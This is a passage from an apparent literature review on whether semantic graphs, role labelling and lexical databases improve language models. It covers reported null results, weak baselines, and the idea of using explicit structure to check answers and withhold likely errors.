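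Nguyen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training with meaning graphs. Two of their 36 comparisons with text-only training showed a statistically significant difference, one in each direction, and chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5% threshold. The gains Zhang and colleagues reported seem to have come from weak baselines. Their Llama scored 35.5 F1 at judging whether one sentence follows from another when trained on text alone, and 54.9 when trained with graphs. Nguyen and colleagues got 90.9 and 91.3 in the same two conditions. Even BERT reaches about 91% accuracy on that dataset.

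The models already scored above 90% on several of these tasks, so Nguyen and colleagues also tried four harder ones with longer texts, including LogiQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. Graphs didn't help there either. Training the models to turn graphs back into sentences first, which should have taught them the format, also didn't help. A further test, based on the probabilities the models assigned to text, indicated that the graphs gave the models no information about relations that they couldn't already get from the sentence.

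*Rethinking Semantic Parsing for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed telling a model to use semantic parsing to understand the input, without supplying a parse. Any benefit would have to come from knowledge the model already has.

### Knowledge from pretraining and explicit checks

Pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text may already give models most of what these methods add. BERT large alone scored 67.8 on AddSent in Xu and colleagues' experiment, while the Knowledge Aided Reader scored 60.1 with WordNet. Xu and colleagues' method added 4.1 points to BERT base and 2.0 to BERT large. The constraints in Zhou and colleagues' experiment also improved BERT less than the weaker models on meaning-changing items.

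Models also seem to learn some sentence structure without explicit labels. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found individual units in language models that responded selectively to particular roles, such as who performed an action or when it happened. Disabling the units for time affected how the models handled that role at every size tested. But in large models, the units for the performer of an action interfered with the task.

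A lexical database might help even though AMR did not. A parser derives an AMR graph from the sentence itself, so the graph mainly repeats information already in the text. WordNet and ConceptNet can add facts the text doesn't contain, for example that the 1790s are the nineties of a century. Common facts like this were almost certainly in a large language model's training data, so a database is more likely to help with rare terms.

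However, a model can contain knowledge without using it. The network that Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues trained on two spheres kept the relevant information but did not use it, and an explicit comparison could force a model to take such information into account. *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that adding lexical knowledge to BERT's attention still made it more robust on an altered test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it reached human-level accuracy. In *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling*, Youm, Jones and Dorr (2026) similarly argue that language models often lack explicit structural constraints. Their faster semantic role labeller would speed up such checks, but it doesn't show that a language model needs them.

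Explicit structure might be more useful for checking answers than for producing them. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a check flags 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. If the system withholds the flagged answers, 72 of the remaining 80 are correct, so accuracy on the answers it gives rises from 80% to 90% without any change to the model. The check only has to flag a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, in cases where the model's own confidence doesn't signal an error.

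Chen and Durrett's results on confidence are the best evidence for this use. Their match scores came from BERT, not a database, so the benefit came from comparing the question with the passage part by part. Jin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues gave the model the graph before it answered and measured only the quality of the output. Their null and negative results are therefore evidence against using graphs as input, but they don't show whether a similar comparison could detect a current language model's confident mistakes.
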